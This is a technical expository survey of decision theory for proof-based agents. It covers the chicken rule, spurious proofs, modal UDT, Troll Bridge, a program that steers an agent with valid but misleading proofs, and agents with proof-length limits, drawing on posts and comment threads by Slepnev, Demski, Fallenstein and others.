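Slepnev originally wrote that a proof of A() ≠ 1 would make the system inconsistent. A reader pointed out that it would only make the system unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. A later exchange in the comments shows that whether the system would be inconsistent or only unsound depends on the order of the checks in step 1.

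Let a be the action A checks first. If PA proves A() ≠ a, then PA also proves that this proof exists and, from A's code, that A therefore takes a. So PA proves both A() = a and A() ≠ a, and is inconsistent.

Let b be the action A checks second, and suppose PA proves A() ≠ b. PA alone can't prove that A takes b, because A would take a instead if PA also proved A() ≠ a. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent rules out that case, so PA plus this axiom proves both A() = b and A() ≠ b. PA therefore proves its own inconsistency, which is possible for a consistent system but not for a sound one.

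Lemma 2 says that certain sentences have no proof in PA. PA cannot prove this lemma, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency.

Fortunately, PA can't complete the argument. If PA proved A() = 1, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and A would take both boxes at step 1. Proving that A takes one box requires a stronger system, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A proof in such a system doesn't trigger the chicken rule, because A only responds to proofs in PA. This answers one commenter's objection that any system able to prove the result would trigger the rule and must therefore be unsound.

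Slepnev sees this as the model's appeal. A is still a deterministic part of the universe, but "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach". We can therefore compare the two actions in PA without proving which one A takes.

### Two agents that check actions in a different order

Slepnev's result carries over to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, because PA proves that they act alike. He made no claim about programs that differ. A commenter asked what A would do if PA proved that it takes neither action. The answer was that A would take whichever action it checked first, and that the order doesn't matter because PA could prove this only if it were unsound.

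A Prisoner's Dilemma from 2013 shows that the order does matter. A lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets 0, and mutual cooperation gives each player more than mutual defection, with both amounts between 0 and 5. Agents A and B differ only in step 1, where A considers defection first and B considers cooperation first. Each cooperates with a copy of itself, but when they play each other, A gives up and B does not cooperate.

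The explanation uses models of PA, which are structures in which all the axioms of PA are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but there are others, and anything PA proves is true in all of them. Since PA can't prove that it is consistent, it has a model in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. This model contains a "number" that is supposed to code a proof of a contradiction, but it is larger than every ordinary number, so it doesn't correspond to a proof anybody could write down.

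In this model, every sentence counts as provable, so both agents stop at their first check. A defects and gets 5, while B cooperates and gets 0. Any action conditional that PA proves must also be true in this model, so 5 is the only payoff PA could prove for A's defecting, and 0 is the only one it could prove for B's cooperating.

Suppose PA proved a payoff for each of A's actions. A would record 5 for defecting, which is the most it can get, and would defect. Since PA is sound, A would really get 5, so B would have to cooperate. But B can record only 0 for cooperating, and defecting gives it more, so B never cooperates. Therefore PA does not prove a payoff for every one of A's actions, and A gives up.

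The two agents differ only in the order of checks that all come back negative, so in the ordinary numbers the difference has no effect on anything they do in step 1. The order matters because their proofs must also cover the inconsistent case, where it makes them act differently. In general, the only payoff such an agent can prove for the action it checks first is the payoff it would get in the inconsistent case.

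One suggested repair was for the agent to go through the theorems of PA and take action a on reaching the first theorem of the form A() ≠ a. The agent's behavior then depends on the order of the theorems instead of the order of the actions. Two agents that list the theorems in different orders can still fail to cooperate, unless PA proves that the first such theorem on each list would lead them to the same action.

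Another suggestion replaced the chicken rule with a more powerful oracle. For each action a, the oracle would find the highest u for which PA proves "if A() = a then U() is at least u". The agent would take the action with the highest such u, or return an error if there was no highest value. Löb's theorem implies that this agent returns an error. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then PA proves that it takes no action, so PA proves every payoff for every action. There is then no highest value, and the agent returns an error. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error.

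### Modal UDT and an action that pays unless it is provably untaken

Different agents are not the only difficulty. The rule can also mislead a single agent about one of its own actions.

Modal UDT is Soares and Fallenstein's best-first procedure with a provability oracle, expressed in the provability logic GL. For each outcome, it checks the actions in a fixed order. It has no separate chicken rule because checking the best outcome first has the same effect.

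Consider a universe with two actions. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. Writing A₁ and A₂ for "the agent takes action 1" and "the agent takes action 2", the payoffs are

- U = 10 ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁
- U = 5 ↔ A₂
- U = 0 ↔ A₁ ∧ □¬A₁

PA is sound, so if an agent takes an action, PA never proves that the agent doesn't take it. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore gets 10, including a one-line program that always takes action 1. Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5.

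The argument shows that PA proves the sentence A₁ → □¬A₁, which we call X. X means that if the agent takes action 1, then it is provable that it doesn't. PA proves each line below.

1. □X → □(A₁ → U = 0), because A₁ and □¬A₁ together are the condition for a payoff of 0.
2. □(A₂ → U = 5), from the definition of the universe. The agent's search therefore ends at the latest when it asks whether action 2 brings 5.
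3. A₁ → (□(A₁ → U = 10) ∨ □(A₁ → U = 5)), because these are the only earlier questions that could lead it to take action 1.
4. (□X ∧ A₁) → □¬A₁, because lines 1 and 3 give two different payoffs for action 1, so PA proves that the agent does not take it.
5. □X → X, which is line 4 rearranged.
6. X, by Löb's theorem.

X implies that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". The agent can't take action 1, because if it did, X would give a PA proof that it doesn't.

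PA can also prove that the agent takes action 1 exactly when PA is inconsistent. If PA is inconsistent, it proves that action 1 brings 10, which is the first thing the agent checks, so the agent takes action 1. Conversely, suppose the agent takes action 1. By X, PA proves that it doesn't. Then PA also proves, vacuously, that action 1 brings 10, and it can prove that the agent responds to this proof by taking action 1. So PA is inconsistent.

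The agent therefore evaluates action 1 only by its results in models where PA is inconsistent. The chicken rule guarantees that the agent takes every action in some model of PA, so it has something to reason about. But the agent might take an action only in models where a faulty proof leads it to, and in this example the universe returns 0 in exactly those models.

Nothing in the agent's evidence suggests a problem, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each action. By contrast, in a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, modal UDT can't prove the payoff of either action, so it takes its default action. It may choose badly, but the absence of proofs shows that it couldn't compare the actions.

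The agent in this example would have got more by taking the other action, so its failure is hard to defend by saying that every agent fails somewhere. Every agent does fail in some universe, because a universe can always include a copy of a particular agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. However, that agent would be punished whatever it did, since its copy would do the same.

A better defence uses the fact that the agent fails only when it and the universe refer to the same proof system. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is consistent", while the universe still refers to proofs in PA. If PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and PA is consistent, then PA does not also prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. The stronger system can therefore prove that action 1 brings 10. This is the first statement the agent tries to prove, so it takes action 1. PA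 can prove this whole implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the agent gets 10. But the agent fails again if the universe refers to the stronger system, so no single choice of system is safe against all such universes.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) illustrates this kind of failure with a story, using results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. A troll under the bridge will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", which in the purely logical version means that PA is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for crossing the bridge safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 for wading across instead.

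Eisenstat had used almost the same structure in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The modal UDT example is also similar, since its agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent.

The agent in *Troll Bridge* looks for proofs of what each action pays and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. If it can't prove anything useful, it stays off the bridge. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Working inside PA:

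1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. From its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. Either of these conflicts with P, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA then also proves, vacuously, that crossing pays 10, and it can prove that this makes the agent cross. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

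These steps prove □P → P, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. PA also proves that staying off the bridge yields 0, so the agent stays off.

The chicken rule enters at step 4, where a proof that the agent won't cross makes it cross. The original post goes directly from step 3 to the inconsistency, and commenters supplied the missing reasoning. Another commenter noticed that the post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The version above avoids this by dropping both assumptions before applying the theorem. This doesn't weaken the argument, because P already begins with "if the agent crosses".

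Demski does not think the agent's decision is unreasonable, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs in PA can't establish that. He objects that the agent is certain crossing would end in disaster, when it should be unsure. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

Gurkenglas thought the reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge will blow up.

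Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger leads to checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would botch the rest, so the move must be bad. Demski later accepted that it can be reasonable to expect further mistakes after making a move that looks bad, but he still objected when the expected mistakes are the only reason the move looks bad. He also conceded that the proof-based agent might be closer to the reasonable case, because it has independent grounds for never taking a risk it can't prove safe.

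Another commenter argued that an agent using PA should think that its actions affect PA's consistency, as any impossible event would. The commenter's example was a ball that both stopped and kept rolling, which would also make PA inconsistent. Demski answered that PA proves the ball doesn't do both. PA rules out a true contradiction, but doesn't settle whether a contradiction has a proof. This answers the ball example but not the whole objection, since the agent's own code ties its crossing to provability.

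Another objection was that the result depends on the agent's default action. If the agent crosses when it finds no useful proof, then crossing no longer implies that PA is inconsistent, and the argument fails. Demski suggested a troll that also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He thought this could recover the proof, though he hadn't checked it in detail. A troll designed around the agent's code is a less natural opponent, but Demski argued that an agent should be reasonable whatever its default.

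### Agents that weigh probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the troll will blow up the bridge, crossing has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, far more than staying off, so one would expect it to cross.

Demski shows that it may not. His agent gives probability 1 to anything provable and 0 to anything refutable. It crosses the bridge if its probability of crossing is 0, and stays off if its probability of staying off is 0. This chicken rule for probabilities ensures that the agent never has to condition on an event of probability 0. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays off if the expected payoffs are equal. If the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0, the troll blows up the bridge.

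Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10 and the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, because it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Again, if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing pays −10, so the agent is certain of it and stays off.

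The size of the loss makes no difference. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in the explosion, crossing would be worthwhile unless it were more than 99.99999% sure the bridge would blow up. The agent would still refuse, because the Löbian proof makes it completely sure. The objection is stronger here than in the purely logical version, because the agent could in principle take a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing is bad.

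Perhaps the agent could learn that the bridge is safe by occasionally crossing it at random. Demski thinks that random exploration is another form of the chicken rule. One can change the rule "take any action you prove you won't take" to "take any action to which you assign probability 0", and then to "take any action to which you assign probability below ε". Taking each action at random with a small probability is only slightly different from this last rule. All of these rules stop the agent from being too sure of what it will do.

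For an exploring agent, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore. If there is a proof that crossing yields −10, the agent crosses only when it is exploring or when the chicken rule applies. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so the Löbian argument works as before.

The argument also assumes that the agent already believes everything provable, which no real reasoner does. Demski says it is enough for the agent to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find the Löbian one. A commenter objected that if □ means "the agent can find a proof", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski agreed that the bounded version is more complicated and needs further assumptions, because a limited search might miss the proof.

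Logical inductors give a more realistic test. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them over time, like a market in which traders bet on what will turn out to be true. Demski says, without proof, that an exploring agent that uses one may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each crossing, until it notices the Löbian proof and stops.

The results in *passing troll bridge*, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, are more tentative. One variant of logical induction raises a sentence's probability to 100% as soon as the sentence is proved, and Diffractor concludes that it "probably converges to failure". The standard version does not make this jump, but a different Löbian loophole appears to let it fail too. If "crossing blows up the bridge" were proved, anybody could make a risk-free profit by betting on that sentence. A trader could bet enough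 to convince the agent, which would then stay off the bridge.

The extension to agents with perfect logical beliefs has an explicit proof, but the extension to logical inductors is less certain. The argument also doesn't apply to every agent that learns. A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning might also avoid a bridge that blows up whenever it explores. But if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it will cross for that reason, be rewarded and keep crossing. Demski does not count this avoidance as a real case of Troll Bridge, because it depends on the agent's initial expectations.

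### Self-knowledge and the need for the rule

The chicken rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves the payoff of each action and that A follows its three steps, but it can't prove that A takes one box. Anyone else who reasons only in PA can't predict A's choice either, which is a serious drawback in games between agents.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule doesn't achieve its purpose. Suppose an agent always pictures the number of the note it is about to take, and never the other number. Brain scans might show that it will picture 5, without any direct proof that it will take the five. But if it took the ten, it would picture 10. Assuming that it takes the ten therefore implies that it pictures both numbers, which contradicts the fact that it pictures only one, and any payoff follows from the contradiction.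 A perfect predictor's prediction could replace the mental picture in this argument. The post concludes that the rule is "a hack", since the agent has proved something only about a correlate of its choice.

This objection doesn't work against an agent with a provability oracle. If PA proves that the agent will picture only 5, and that taking the ten would mean picturing 10, then one more step proves that it doesn't take the ten. The agent uses the oracle to check whether such a proof exists, and since it does, the chicken rule makes the agent take the ten. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search, which might find the false payoff without taking the extra step.

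An agent that follows the chicken rule has to be so ignorant of its own choice that no sound proof system for it can include accurate brain scans that settle what it will do. The agent would respond to such a scan by doing something else. A human, by contrast, can usually be told "you're going to take the ten" and take it anyway.

A comment under Slepnev's original post raises a related doubt. The rule gives PA a consistent account of what would follow from each action, but replacing A with an equivalent program that PA can't understand would have the same effect. Doing so would require finding every copy of A in the universe, which is the problem proof search was supposed to solve. The rule at least avoids this step, since A makes its own behaviour unprovable wherever its code appears.

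In the rule's defense, the uniqueness result for simple oracle agents shows that any such agent that always gets the best payoff must contain a form of the chicken rule. In that setting, an agent can't always choose well without losing self-knowledge, so calling the rule a hack doesn't identify a better agent. The loss is also only relative to one system, since ZFC can prove what an agent using PA does.

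But the result covers only universes where the payoff depends on the action alone and PA can prove each action's payoff. It doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma with different orders of checking, because PA can't prove what the other player will do. It doesn't cover the modal UDT example or Troll Bridge either, because their payoffs also depend on what is provable. So the result doesn't show that the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks in these cases, or that every good agent for them must have the rule.

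Demski doesn't think Troll Bridge is a good enough reason to drop the chicken rule, since spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind are much more common. Another possible response is to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard, but it troubles him that an agent could get across just by ignoring a proof whose only support is that the agent accepts it.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers a solution in which the agent follows logic more loosely, so that proofs do not fully convince it. He finds this unprincipled because improving the agent's logic would then make its decisions worse, and the theory of good reasoning gives no reason to stop improving it at that point.

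His own proposal is to separate what the agent expects if it crosses from what follows logically from "the agent crosses". Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing, even under the assumption that crossing provably yields −10. Under that assumption, it would still cross because it expects a good payoff, so the troll would have no reason to blow up the bridge. The step from "it is provable that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad" then fails, and Löb's theorem does not apply. No proof that crossing is bad ever appears, so the agent never actually has to ignore one.

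A commenter on *Troll Bridge* worried that such an agent would be willing to disregard conclusive evidence. Demski accepts that any solution has this drawback, because an agent whose expectations always follow the proofs will fail. He still wants the expectations to match experience whenever the agent takes the action. He also thinks they should normally agree with ordinary conditional probabilities, arguing that a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the agent.

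One could change the troll to punish any agent whose expectations differ from what is provable. Demski replies that this would punish every way of crossing except one that already fails, so the agent would no longer be missing a better choice.

Demski had not constructed an agent of this kind by 2021, and it is unclear whether one would need the chicken rule. In one version, the agent's expectations are a basic part of its beliefs, so they remain defined even for actions it is sure it won't take, and it doesn't need the rule. Demski suspects that this version learns badly in problems like Newcomb's. He also considers a version that learns from bets on an action, which are refunded if the agent doesn't take that action. This version would probably still need the rule, because if the agent is certain not to take an action, every bet on it is refunded and the agent learns nothing about the action's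 payoff.

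## A proof searcher that returns only valid but misleading proofs

The agents described so far search for proofs themselves, so their designer can choose a safe search order. An agent could instead get its proofs from a separate program and check only that they are valid. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (posted as cousin_it, 2012) shows that a valid proof can lead such an agent to the worse action, even though a sound system has no valid proofs of false sentences.

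### Why the proof has to come from a program

The example grew out of the comments on *Decision Theories* (2012), a post by the LessWrong user orthonormal about a tournament between programs that can read each other's code. Orthonormal suspected that a rival programmer could steer an agent to a spurious proof before it found a genuine one. Nesov couldn't see how. If the agent starts by checking any proof it receives, a misleading proof would have to establish what the agent does when it reads that same proof, and the more the agent reads, the longer the proof has to be.

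Slepnev's first version had this problem. The agent A took a proof P as input, and P had to prove something about A(P), the action A takes given P. But a sentence about A(P) contains P written out in full, so P would have to contain a complete copy of itself plus additional text.

His solution was to have a program Q produce the proof. A sentence about A(Q()) only has to contain the code of Q, which can be short even if the proof is very long.

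- U pays 5 if A(Q()) = 1, and 10 otherwise.
- A checks whether its input is a valid proof of a sentence of the form "if A(Q()) = a then U() = u, and if A(Q()) ≠ a then U() ≤ u". If it is, A takes action a. If not, A chooses in some other way.

A sentence of this form is a best-action claim. It joins an action conditional for a to an upper limit on what A gets by doing anything else. Let X be the best-action claim for the worse action:

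if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5.

Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. X and Q refer to each other, which the recursion theorem allows.

### How Löb's theorem makes the claim true

1. Suppose X is provable. Q tries every proof, so it finds a proof of X and returns it.
2. A checks the proof, which is valid, and takes action 1.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because A(Q()) ≠ 1 is false.
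4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Q therefore finds its proof, and A takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

This doesn't mean that the proof system is unsound, as one reader realized after asking whether it did. The second half of X is an ordinary "if … then" statement, though it looks like a false report that the alternative yields at most 5. A's taking action 1 is enough to make the statement true. PA also proves the natural claim for action 2, that taking it yields 10 and anything else yields at most 10. Both best-action claims are true theorems, and A acts on the one whose proof it receives.

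The payoff in X has to be the real payoff of action 1. If Q looked for a proof that action 1 yields 20, A would act on the proof and get 5, making the claim false. Step 3 would fail, and Löb's theorem would not apply. But Q can still make A take any action by overstating how bad the others are.

Q is very slow because it goes through all proofs in order. Slepnev wondered whether a faster program could build the proof directly. The commenter gRR sketched an output in three parts: a proof that X is true if the output is a valid proof of X, a proof that the output is a valid proof of X, and X itself. The second part is difficult because a line-by-line check of the whole output would be longer than the output. This part would need a shorter, more general argument, which gRR described but didn't write out.

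### What makes the searcher dangerous

According to Nesov, the provability of the spurious claim implies its truth because Q ignores natural proofs and accepts only a spurious one, and the agent acts on what Q returns. An ordinary searcher differs from Q only in accepting any proof, natural or spurious. Nesov called Q's selectivity "motivated skepticism" and found it striking that this was enough to make the chosen proof exist, since one might have expected Q to search forever.

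X is also an indirect way of saying that A takes action 1, since U gives 5 or less only in that case. A later explainer, *pitfalls with proofs*, leaves out the payoffs and describes a robot that takes an action whenever it is shown a proof that it will. If "the robot takes the five" is provable, the robot takes the five, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable. The explainer concludes that someone could make the robot do anything by showing it such proofs.

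A commenter objected that the robot could then prove that it takes two incompatible actions, and that the sentence should refer to the particular proof the robot reads. This is a fair criticism of the simplified version, because if PA could prove "if it is provable that the robot takes a, then it takes a" for two different actions, PA would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Slepnev's example avoids the problem because X is about A's response to one searcher, Q. A searcher for action 2 would be a different program, Q′, and A can take action 1 when it reads the proof from Q and action 2 when it reads the proof from Q′.

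The chicken rule would stop A from acting on X, provided A applied the rule before reading its input. A proof of X gives a proof that A doesn't take action 2, so under the rule A would take action 2 and make X false. If PA is sound, X therefore has no proof. But Q would search for one forever, and an agent that waited for Q's output would never act.

### Which agents are exposed

The harmful half of X is a claim about what happens if A doesn't take action 1. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains that an agent that never needs such a claim is safe. It considers agents that take an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. Such an agent would take the five only if it had proved that doing so pays at least 7. This is false, so a sound system can't prove it, however strange the search. The drawback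 is that the agent accepts any action that meets its threshold, even if a much better one is available.

The problem also affects agents that don't need to prove that an action is the best of all, which realistic agents can rarely do. Fallenstein shows this for the "meliorizer", which has a default action and departs from it only if it finds a proof that another action yields more. Suppose the default is to take the ten. The agent may prove that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 1, and so take the five. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 1" is then vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the ten. Comparing two actions is enough to cause the problem, because the agent has to prove something about the one it rejects.

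*Decision Theories* considers two other restrictions. The first forbids the agent to deduce its own action as a step in a proof. This fails because the agent might deduce a statement about numbers that encodes the same fact, and no program can recognize every such encoding. The second, for games between two programs, lets the agent prove only how the opponent's action depends on its own, then look up the payoff in a table. Orthonormal couldn't find a way to exploit this agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the agent needs a table it can trust, and a spurious conditional about the other program could still make it defect against its own copy or take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

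Dmytry, a commenter on Slepnev's post, suggested treating the output of the agent A as an unknown quantity and hiding A's source code from it. Slepnev replied that A has to recognize sentences about A to check the proofs it receives, which seems to require knowing its own code. Dmytry also suggested giving the agent a small chance of changing its mind at random. Slepnev responded with Newcomb's problem, in which U runs the agent twice. If both runs use the same random source, the agent has already been given the locations of its copies in the problem description. If the sources are independent, a random change in one run gives no information about the other, and the agent must still work out logically how the runs are related.

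### How the same thing could happen by accident

Q can arise unintentionally. Slepnev supposes that U runs a long computation before it returns 10. A natural proof that action 2 is best has to work through this computation to show that the result is 10. The spurious proof of X doesn't need to include it, because that proof only covers what happens when A takes action 1. The computation therefore makes the natural proof longer but leaves the spurious one about the same length.

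Suppose a designer tries to save time by making the searcher begin with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. In this universe, it begins with action 1. While it looks only for best-action claims about action 1, it works much like Q. If X is provable, the searcher finds a proof of X or of another best-action claim for action 1. A then takes action 1 and gets 5, so X is true. If the searcher looks for long enough, Löb's theorem applies as before, and the searcher never gets to action 2.

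The outcome is less clear if the searcher tries all proofs in order of length, regardless of which action they concern. The steps from "X is provable" to "A takes action 1" now require that no rival claim has a shorter proof. PA could establish this by checking all the shorter proofs one at a time, but that check would be far longer than the proofs it has to come before. The long computation removes one short rival, the natural proof for action 2, but there may be others.

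In another variant, U gives 0 after the long computation instead of 10. Action 1 is now better, but a natural proof of this still has to work through the computation to show that it ends in 0. The proof by Löb's theorem is shorter, so A may take the right action because of a spurious proof. X is the same sentence in both universes, but in this one it also has a natural proof. A would take action 1 whichever proof it read, so its behavior here wouldn't reveal the fault.

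### Can the universe set the trap by itself?

In Slepnev's example, the searcher causes the problem. Orthonormal asked whether the universe U could cause the same problem when the searcher isn't designed to mislead. If A searches through proofs in order of length and acts on the first best-action claim it finds, could someone write U so that a particular spurious proof comes first? Orthonormal also asked whether, for an agent with an oracle, U could make the genuine claim unprovable and a chosen spurious one provable. Slepnev didn't know the answer to either question.

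The commenter gRR made several attempts at the first. A no longer has an input, so X is now "if A() = 1 then U() = 5, and if A() ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". In the earliest attempt, U searched for a proof of X up to a very large length N, and returned 5 for action 1 if it found one. Slepnev objected that PA can't easily prove □X → X here, because A might first find a different claim about which action is best and act on that. Q had avoided this problem by searching for only one sentence.

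Next, gRR tried to rule out proofs of any other best-action claim. If U found a proof of such a claim, with action a and payoff u, it would return u − 1 if A took a and u + 1 otherwise. Either way the claim would be false, so a sound system would have no short proof of it. But a proof in PA can't assume that PA is sound, or even consistent. So gRR argued that either □X → X holds or PA proves a contradiction, in which case PA proves everything, including □X → X. Slepnev pointed out that the second case gives only □(□X → X), and PA can't go from there to □X → X itself. He thought the proof lacked a central idea and that manipulating symbols wouldn't repair it.

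A third universe searches for a proof of X before it looks for any rivals. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. This makes □X → X easy to prove, since a proof of X within the limit makes U pay exactly what X states. But this holds for every agent, so U always finds the proof and never reaches the line that pays 10 for action 2. Action 1 is therefore the best action and, as gRR recognized, no agent is misled.

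### gRR's last attempt

The last universe searches in a stronger system than the agent does. A looks through proofs in PA, in order of length, for a best-action claim. U looks through proofs of length up to N, in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, for a proof that A() = 1. If U finds one, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. If it doesn't, it returns 10 for action 2 and 0 for anything else. This universe doesn't have the third one's fault. A program that always takes action 2 gets 10 here, because a sound system can't prove that it takes action 1.

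The argument that A takes action 1 uses three sentences.

- T: A() = 1.
- S: for some u, if A() = 1 then U() = u, and if A() ≠ 1 then U() < u.
- R: a best-action claim holds for some action other than 1.

Condensed, it runs as follows inside the stronger system.

1. If U finds a proof of T, then S is true, by the code of U.
2. If S is true, then R is false.
3. If R is false, then PA does not prove R, because PA is consistent.
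4. If U finds a proof of T, then PA proves that it does, and so PA proves S.
5. If PA proves S and does not prove R, then A acts on a claim about action 1, so T is true.
6. So if U finds a proof of T, then T is true, and T follows by Löb's theorem.

Slepnev questioned the second step. Suppose A() = 2 and U() = 0. R is true, because the best-action claim for action 2 with payoff 0 holds. S is also true with u = 1, because "if A() = 1 then U() = 1" is vacuously true and U() is less than 1. So S doesn't imply that R is false. Slepnev asked whether the step relied on some special feature of gRR's A and U.

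No such feature could make it work. In the outcome gRR was hoping for, where A() = 1 and U() = 5, S is true with u = 5. But R is also true, because the best-action claim for action 2 with payoff 5 holds. Its first half is vacuously true, and its second half only requires that U() be at most 5. S and R are both true whenever A and U halt. Both are built from ordinary conditionals, so S can't express that action 1 is better in the sense that matters.

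The fifth step needs the missing premise. If A halts with 1 and U halts with 5, PA proves both facts by tracing the programs, and therefore proves R. So PA proves R in exactly the case where gRR needs PA not to prove it. gRR needed to show that A finds a claim about action 1 before it finds a rival claim. That is a fact about the lengths of proofs, and it doesn't follow from assuming that PA is consistent.

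gRR did not follow up with a repair. *Decision Theories* still credits gRR with proving that a game with malicious code can dupe an agent whose own proof searcher is good. The argument in the thread doesn't support that claim, but its failure doesn't show that A would take action 2 in gRR's universe.

### Later answers

The modal UDT example comes close to answering orthonormal's question about oracles. In its universe, PA proves a misleading payoff for the better action and can't prove the genuine one. The trap is built entirely into the universe. However, the agent in this example checks payoffs from best to worst, while orthonormal's agent looks for claims about which action is best.

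Demski and Garrabrant's complicated version of the five-and-ten universe suggests that the answer is yes for searches by length. Their argument is informal, however, and treats only briefly the step that defeated gRR, which is proving that the spurious claim comes first. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which the misleading conditional has a short proof and the genuine one has only a long proof, but its agent looks for a single sentence and never compares proof lengths.

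An agent can avoid the question by searching from the best outcome to the worst instead of by length. But *A different angle on UDT* points out that this works only because PA can't prove what the agent does. If a separate best-first searcher used ZFC to advise an agent that searches in PA, it could prove which actions the agent doesn't take. It would then recommend bad ones, because conditionals about actions the agent doesn't take are vacuously true.

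## Agents with a limit on proof length

A program running on a real computer can't consult a provability oracle, so it has to stop looking for proofs at some point. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Slepnev describes an agent A that checks every proof up to a maximum length N. It lists all the action conditionals it has proved and takes the action with the highest payoff on the list. If the list is empty, it can return a random action. The agent always halts, and a programmer could write it in any ordinary language, though Slepnev says it is completely impractical.

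### Why short spurious proofs should do no harm

A spurious conditional about action a depends on a proof of A() ≠ a. The obvious proof traces A's run, which includes checking every string of up to N symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are more than 50ᴺ such strings, so the proof is far longer than N symbols and A never checks it.

This argument assumes that there is no shorter way to prove what A does, which Löb's theorem makes doubtful. Slepnev's post has another argument that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose the highest payoff on A's list is u, from the conditional "if A() = a then U() = u". A takes a, so the first half of the conditional is true. If PA is sound, the second half is true too, so A gets u. Spurious conditionals about other actions may be on the list, but their payoffs are no higher than u, so they don't make A worse off.

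So A gets the best payoff if N is large enough for it to find the genuine conditional for the best action. In Newcomb's problem, A finds that taking one box pays 1,000,000, so the highest payoff on its list is at least 1,000,000, and A gets that highest payoff. Taking the highest payoff from a complete list protects A in the same way as asking about the highest payoffs first.

A commenter drew the stronger conclusion that A finds only one payoff for each action. Suppose A proved that taking both boxes pays 1,000 and also that it pays 7. Together these would prove that A doesn't take both boxes, and therefore that taking both pays 2,000,000. A would then take both boxes, and PA would be inconsistent. This argument works only if the combined proof also fits within the limit N, so the list could still include a spurious proof just under the limit.

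A can't use this reasoning to predict its own choice. It would have to prove that "taking both boxes pays 2,000,000" has no proof within the limit, which would imply that PA has no short proof of a contradiction. PA can prove this for any given length N by checking all the proofs up to that length, but that proof is much longer than N.

The list also has to be complete. Another commenter imagined replacing the proof search with a function that assigns probabilities to sentences, in a universe that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The function might assign 99% probability to both "if A() = 1 then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 5". A would then take action 2, which makes both sentences true. Slepnev replied that such a function could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

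### The limit as a magic constant

U does not specify how large N has to be. For any N, there is a universe that runs such a long computation before returning the best payoff that the genuine proof is longer than N. A then misses the best action, even if it never finds a spurious proof. This is why Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Simply removing the limit doesn't help, because an agent that stops as soon as it has proved a payoff for each action might stop at a spurious proof.

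A few months later, in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev tried to let the agent set its own limit.

1. A searches until it has proved at least one action conditional for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof it found. A searches all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ for a proof of A() ≠ a, for any action a. If it finds one, it takes a.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest payoff from step 1.

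Step 2 is a chicken rule with a limit. Suppose that action 1 yields a utility of 5 and action 2 yields 10, and that A finds a spurious proof in step 1 that action 2 yields 0. The proof has to state a claim about U, so Slepnev expects L to be larger than the length of U's code. In a universe this simple, 10ᴸ symbols are plenty to prove that action 2 yields 10 and to combine the two proofs into a proof of A() ≠ 2. A would find that proof and take action 2. This is impossible if PA is sound, so A never finds the spurious proof.

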